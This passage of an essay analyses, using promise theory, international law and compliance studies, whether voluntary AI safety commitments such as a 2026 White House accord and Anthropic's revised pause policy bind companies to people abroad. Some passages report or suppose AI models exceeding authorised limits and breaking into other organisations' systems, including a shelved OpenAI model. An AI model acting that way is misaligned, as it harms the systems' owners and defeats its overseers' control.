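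In Hart's version, a man promises a friend to look after the friend's aged mother. The mother stands to benefit, like the neighbour with the unwatered garden, but only the friend, who received the promise, acquires a right.

Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, describes the usual view that only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If the companies promised the American people, perhaps a president could release them on the people's behalf. If they promised one another, they could release one another. This second possibility fits well with Margaret Gilbert's theory that a promise is a joint commitment, which the parties can cancel only together. The signers have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could loosen those standards at the same meetings. Neither kind of release would require the nurse's consent.

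American law may also discourage companies from binding one another. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Promises to people who are absent

Some philosophers think a promise can be owed to people who do not know about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hallie Liberto argues that someone can accept a promise after it has begun to bind, even if nobody had identified that person when it was made. On this view, the nurse might accept the companies' promise when she reads about it. But the companies must still have addressed a promise to people like her, and Zuckerberg mentioned only Americans and customers.

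Another philosopher, Albrecht, considers parents who promise a small child a good education. The child cannot accept the promise, so the parents accept it on the child's behalf, which they can do because they are already responsible for the child. A company could accept its own promise on behalf of future people in the same way only if it were already responsible for them, and then at least part of its duty would not come from the promise.

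Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, objects that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Scanlon discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If a promise binds only by creating an expectation, this friend would not be bound by the next promise. Under the same theory, a company would benefit from breaking its safety pledges, because each broken pledge would make the next one less binding.

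Encarnacion tries to repair Scanlon's theory, while Southwood and Friedrich, in *Promises beyond assurance*, offer counterexamples to it. They hold that someone who promises invites another person's trust and betrays it by breaking the promise. This explains why a company wrongs its customers by skipping an audit it promised, but not why it would wrong a nurse whom it never invited to trust it.

The accord may be more like an oath than a promise. Kyle Fruh argues that an oath can bind the person who swears it without being addressed to anyone. If so, the companies could have a duty to keep the accord even if nobody had accepted it, but breaking it would wrong nobody in particular. It is also unclear who could release the companies from it, since Hobbes thought that anyone who can bind himself can release himself.

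### Reliance

Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks of a promise as an invitation to rely on someone by planning around what they will do. Suppose a hospital in Ohio buys a model because the developer says an outside auditor checks its controls. If the developer quietly dismisses the auditor, it has wronged the hospital, which paid for protection it no longer has.

This duty is easier to escape than a promise. Pomona College's notes explain that Scanlon's more general principles about misleading people let someone warn or compensate others instead of doing what they expected. The developer could tell the hospital in good time that the audits will stop, and perhaps pay the cost of switching to another product. The hospital could also agree to the change. The nurse in Kenya made no plans because of the accord, so she seems to have no complaint of this kind.

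But other people's reliance on the promise can make the old woman in Hart's example less safe. Suppose her neighbours used to bring her food, and stopped when they heard that her son's friend had promised to look after her. If he then does nothing, she goes hungry because people believed him. He has wronged her even if she never knew about the promise. Similarly, legislators might drop a bill requiring audits because the companies had pledged to arrange their own. If a company then stopped its audits, people abroad would be in more danger than if nobody had believed the pledge.

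This is probably the best argument that breaking a voluntary commitment can itself wrong outsiders who have never heard of it. Whether it applies to the accord depends on what governments do. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering a FRONTIER Act with many of the same principles, but there is no evidence yet that the accord has delayed it.

The accord could also have some legal effect beyond the people who relied on it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that made none. A court deciding whether a developer had been negligent might ask why it had no outside auditor when six of the leading companies had agreed to hire one.

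### Acknowledging an existing duty

The accord's signers say they believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is worded as a belief rather than a promise, and it also applies to companies that did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were among those who attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

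If one of Microsoft's models broke into the Kenyan hospital's computers, hardly anyone would accept the excuse that Nadella had not signed the accord. Microsoft would have had a duty to keep its model out anyway, and if so, the signatories also had that duty before they signed.

A driver who says "I ought to slow down near the school" acknowledges a duty of this kind. He owes it to the children, including those who did not hear him, and the head teacher cannot release him from it. If the accord is similar, the companies owe care to everyone their models endanger, and neither Trump nor the other signatories can release them from that duty.

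The acknowledgement still limits what companies can argue later. A company that has signed a statement about models breaking into technical systems cannot later claim it was unaware of the danger. If six competitors agree that outside audits are critical to safety, none of them can easily argue that audits are an excessive burden.

However, the older duty requires care, not a particular board committee. A company that replaced its auditor with an equally good government inspector might break the accord without wronging the nurse. People who were promised an auditor would have a stronger complaint.

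| What binds the company | To whom it owes the duty | Who can release it | Does a breach wrong outsiders who never heard of the commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | The people it assured, such as Americans, customers or the other signers | Those people, or someone entitled to speak for them | Not as recipients of the promise |
| Reliance | The people who made plans because of what it said | Each of them; warning or compensation may also be enough | Only if other people's reliance left them less safe |
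| A duty it acknowledged | Everyone it endangers | Nobody else on their behalf | Yes, if the breach means it has not taken enough care |

### When a state gives its word

A state can create a legal obligation by announcing what it will do. In the early 1970s, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. In 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that France would end atmospheric tests after that year's series. The Court held by nine votes to six that these statements legally bound France and left the Court nothing to decide.

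In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, the Court held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intends to be bound. Other states do not have to offer anything in return, accept the declaration or even react to it. Principle F, by contrast, requires the other party to know what the speaker intends. The Court based the obligation on good faith, and added that France had not reserved an arbitrary power to change its mind.

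The rule has limits. In 1986 the Court decided that a remark by Mali's president to the press had not bound Mali, because the circumstances did not show an intention to be bound. When France announced more underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests.

The rule in *Nuclear Tests* gave legal effect to French ministers' statements at a press conference, but it covers only states, so it does not apply to what six executives undertook at the White House. Trump's signature does not change this, because the four layers are undertakings by the companies, not the United States. Contract law does not help much either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts in the English tradition usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in exchange, and the public gave the companies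 nothing. A legislature could make such commitments enforceable, as California did when it required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

### From the 2023 pledges to safety frameworks

The 2026 accord had a predecessor in the eight commitments that seven companies made to President Joe Biden's White House in July 2023. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies presented the commitments as a temporary substitute for law, intended to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

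At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more demanding commitments, and four others joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The frameworks were to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level.

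Most of the frameworks rely on if-then commitments, a term Holden Karnofsky (2024) uses in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay the model until they are. For example, before releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to protect it from theft and prevent users from getting such help.

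People who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if they arrive. An if-then commitment also places little burden on a company until it has a powerful model that it wants to sell. The company usually runs the tests that show whether the model has reached the threshold that triggers the commitment. If the result is ambiguous, the company has a strong reason to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

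### Permission to relax when rivals do

Some frameworks let the developer lower its standards if a competitor does. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed this if a rival's model without equivalent safeguards already posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk openly and to press the American government to regulate.

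OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Before relaxing its requirements, it would have to confirm that a rival's release had changed the situation, announce the decision, and judge that the change in requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Whether the extra risk is small depends on the danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. If a second unprotected model creates an independent 10 per cent chance, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 per cent, almost double. But if the same terrorists would use whichever model was available, the second model might add almost nothing. So the argument is stronger for information that people can already get from the rival than for an agent that might escape its own developer's control.

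These clauses can also trigger one another. Once one company lowers its standards, a second may follow, and a third can then cite both as justification. In a game like the one between the two reactor companies, the clauses partly protect a careful company from a careless rival, but they don't give anyone much assurance that the others will stay careful.

A voluntary safety commitment may include a clause that releases the company if a competitor behaves badly. A company that uses the clause has not broken its promise, because it promised to be careful only on certain conditions. But the arrangement is strange from the point of view of the people in danger, because a competitor's bad behavior can end the company's obligation to be careful.

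### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the required safety measures. This was probably the best-known voluntary commitment in the industry. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

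The company argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic had other reasons as well. Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold had proved harder than expected, governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to implement some of the strongest security measures. Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a commitment to publish its safety goals in a roadmap and report regularly on the risks from its models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

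The news site Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, saw some merit in the new emphasis on public reporting, but warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Critics could add that a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when competition made pausing expensive. A company that drops the promise because competition has become fierce is abandoning it when it was meant to apply.

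Anthropic may not have broken a promise, because its policy had always allowed for amendments and it announced the change openly. This makes the pledge weaker than France's declaration, which the Court thought France could not revoke at will. Anyone who joined the company or bought its products because of the pledge might still feel misled, though Anthropic can reply that it gave them notice.

If the pledge acknowledged an existing duty, that duty remains after the pledge is removed, just as the reactor company's duty would remain after a repeal. In that case, Anthropic's best defence is that a pause would make the people in danger less safe, because worse developers would take its place. This could be true, but it is a prediction about what would happen without Anthropic, and Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if it decided the other way.

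### How well have companies kept their commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments of 2023 into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was only a little over half.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

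A company that scored zero might still have excellent security for its models and say nothing about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in ways that others can verify. This seems right, because a commitment gives little assurance if outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept it.

The study also cannot show how much difference the pledges made. Some companies were already testing their models and publishing the results before July 2023. To measure the effect, we would need to know what the companies that pledged would have done otherwise, or to compare them with similar companies that made no pledges.

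The Seoul commitment to publish a framework is easier to check. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that eventually signed had published one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) assessed these 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and deal with risks, and how they organise responsibility for them.

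The companies' frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that copied the best framework on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development. Most also had no systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought of yet.

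These scores measure what the companies promised, not whether they kept their promises. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly and still score 8 per cent. The standard is also stricter than what the companies accepted in Seoul, where they did not agree to manage risk the way the nuclear industry does, for example. But the Seoul commitments did require them to define intolerable risk, and a framework without clear limits hardly does that. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the assessment.

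Vague wording can also make a breach hard to prove. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had labelled the first release experimental, replied that it was honouring them. The commitments required openness about safety but set no deadline for disclosure about each model, so both sides could claim to be right.

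The new accord has the same weakness, because none of its four layers requires a company to publish what the auditor finds. The reports go to the company's board, so the nurse in Kenya would have no way of knowing that the auditor had found something wrong. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the arrangement as "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

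### A model that OpenAI did not release

Companies do sometimes hold back models. On 28 September 2026, the day before the accord, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. No law was reported to require the decision.

This is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a profitable model even when the law doesn't stop its release. It also suggests that internal tests can affect what a company does, since OpenAI could have treated its tests as a formality and released the model with a warning.

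But it doesn't show why OpenAI held back. Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. OpenAI, too, had self-interested reasons to be careful. Its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and Crowell & Moring say regulators, state attorneys general and congressional committees are increasingly aggressive in investigating alleged harms from AI. An accident with a model that had failed the company's own tests would have been very hard to defend in court. OpenAI could also keep selling its earlier models, so the delay cost it less than it would have cost a firm with nothing else to sell.

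The decision is even weaker evidence that voluntary commitments work. OpenAI might have shelved the model even if it had never published a framework, and California's law now gives it a legal reason to follow the one it has. We also learn that a company has held back a model only if the company announces it or someone tells a journalist, and we rarely learn that a company released a model despite poor results in internal tests. We therefore cannot infer from a few known cases how often companies hold models back.

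If OpenAI had a duty not to release an agent that ignores its limits, it owed that duty to the people whose systems the agent might have broken into, including the nurse's hospital, and it met that duty. This holds whether or not they knew about the tests. But they could not have required OpenAI to withhold the agent, and OpenAI can reverse that decision without their consent.
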